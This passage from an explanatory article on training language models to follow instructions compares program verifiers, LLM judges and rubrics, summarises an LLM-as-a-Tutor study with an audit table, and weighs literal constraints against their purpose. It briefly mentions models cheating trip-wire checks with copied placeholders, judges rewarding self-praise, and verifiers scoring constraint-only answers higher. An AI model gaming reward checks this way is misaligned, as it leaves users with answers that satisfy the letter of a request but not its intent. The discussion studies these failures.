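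Even the better examples have mistakes. One prompt calls for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. With an untrained judge, the model wrote the invitation and then revised it repeatedly, counting exclamation marks as it went. With the trained judge, it wrote one clean invitation, but used ten exclamation marks. A program would have caught this error, which is a good reason to keep programs for hard constraints and use judges for the rest.

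### Adding constraints only where they help

Rubrics can also be used to control the constraints. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a larger tutor model, Qwen3-8B, adds constraints while a smaller student model, Qwen3-1.7B, is being trained, but only to requests that the student already handles well. The requests were about 4,000 real ones from WildChat.

The tutor first writes a rubric for each request. At the start of each pass through the data, the student answers the request twice. If either answer has a real weakness, or one is better, the tutor leaves the request unchanged. If both are strong and nearly interchangeable, the tutor adds one constraint to the request and one or two criteria for checking that constraint. The original request and its criteria stay in place.

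A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 100, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s* is the score on a criterion, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the original criteria have a combined weight of 0.8 and the new constraint has a weight of 0.2. A response that answers the request perfectly but misses the constraint scores 80, while one that meets only the constraint scores 20. In verifier-only training, the second response would score higher.

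The student's average over three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 52.0. Training on the original requests with their rubrics gave 50.5, and rewriting the requests with Evol-Instruct gave 50.2. These gaps are small, and each comes from a single training run. In a related test, adding a constraint to every request gave almost no benefit over leaving the requests unchanged. Leaving some requests unchanged, as the tutor did with 46% of them throughout, therefore seems to matter more than the number of constraints.

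Kim and colleagues also audited a sample of 441 of the added constraints. Two judge models answered four questions about each one:

| Question | Passed, GPT-5 mini (%) | Passed, Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatibility:** Can one response meet this constraint and everything stated before it? | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| **Groundedness:** Is it factually correct, and does it refer only to things already in the instruction? | 97.1 | 93.9 |
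| **Self-verifiability:** Can someone check it from the instruction and response alone? | 90.7 | 93.6 |
| **Intent preservation:** Does it keep the original intent? | 99.5 | 96.6 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the tutor, the pass rates were between 97.1% and 100%. The audit measured quality afterward, so it didn't remove the failures from the training data. It also had no human ratings and no comparison with randomly attached constraints, so it's hard to know how strict the judges were.

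One of the paper's examples shows how a constraint can preserve the intent without being useful. The user asked for a friendly email that welcomes an employee back and mentions that company policy requires a doctor's note. The tutor added a requirement to include the policy's specific name, which the user never gave. The response that Kim and colleagues present as a success contains "[Company Policy Name]". This is a sensible placeholder for the user to fill in, but it looks just like the copied placeholders that IFDecorator's trip wires count as cheating.

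### The request or the purpose behind it?

All of these methods do more than a verifier alone to protect an answer to the request as written, but they do much less to protect the purpose behind a constraint. The parent in the earlier example wants vaccination explained to a ten-year-old before an appointment and bans the word "needle". An answer that mentions "a sharp metal point" passes the verifier. A preference model might score it lower for being frightening, and so might IntentCheck, which would be given the child's age and the appointment but not the ban. CALIF's score would hardly change, because one unlikely phrase has little effect on an average over the whole answer.

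None of the methods that keep a verifier allow for harmless breaches. If the ban were the only constraint, a bedtime story that mentioned pine needles would get no reward from the preference method, IntentCheck or CALIF, however good it was. The second signal can be used to withhold a reward from a compliant answer but not to reward a sensible exception.

A rubric could check either a constraint's literal wording or its purpose, depending on how someone words the questions. "Does the response avoid the word 'needle'?" repeats the literal rule, while "Does the response avoid frightening the child about the injection?" states the purpose. Under the second question, a response that describes a sharp metal point would fail, and one that mentions pine needles would pass. The person who sets a constraint is best placed to write this second kind of question. In the AdvancedIF benchmark, the expert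 who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric. But in RIFL's training data, people wrote the prompts and a model generated the rubrics, so any unstated purpose was again a guess.

Developers could ask the people who write training prompts to record why they want each constraint, then base the criteria on those reasons. None of these studies tried this. The reward would depend more on a judge, which would increase the risk of self-praise and missed exclamation marks. The approach would therefore suit some constraints better than others. Counting characters would still be the better test for a video title limited to 100 characters.
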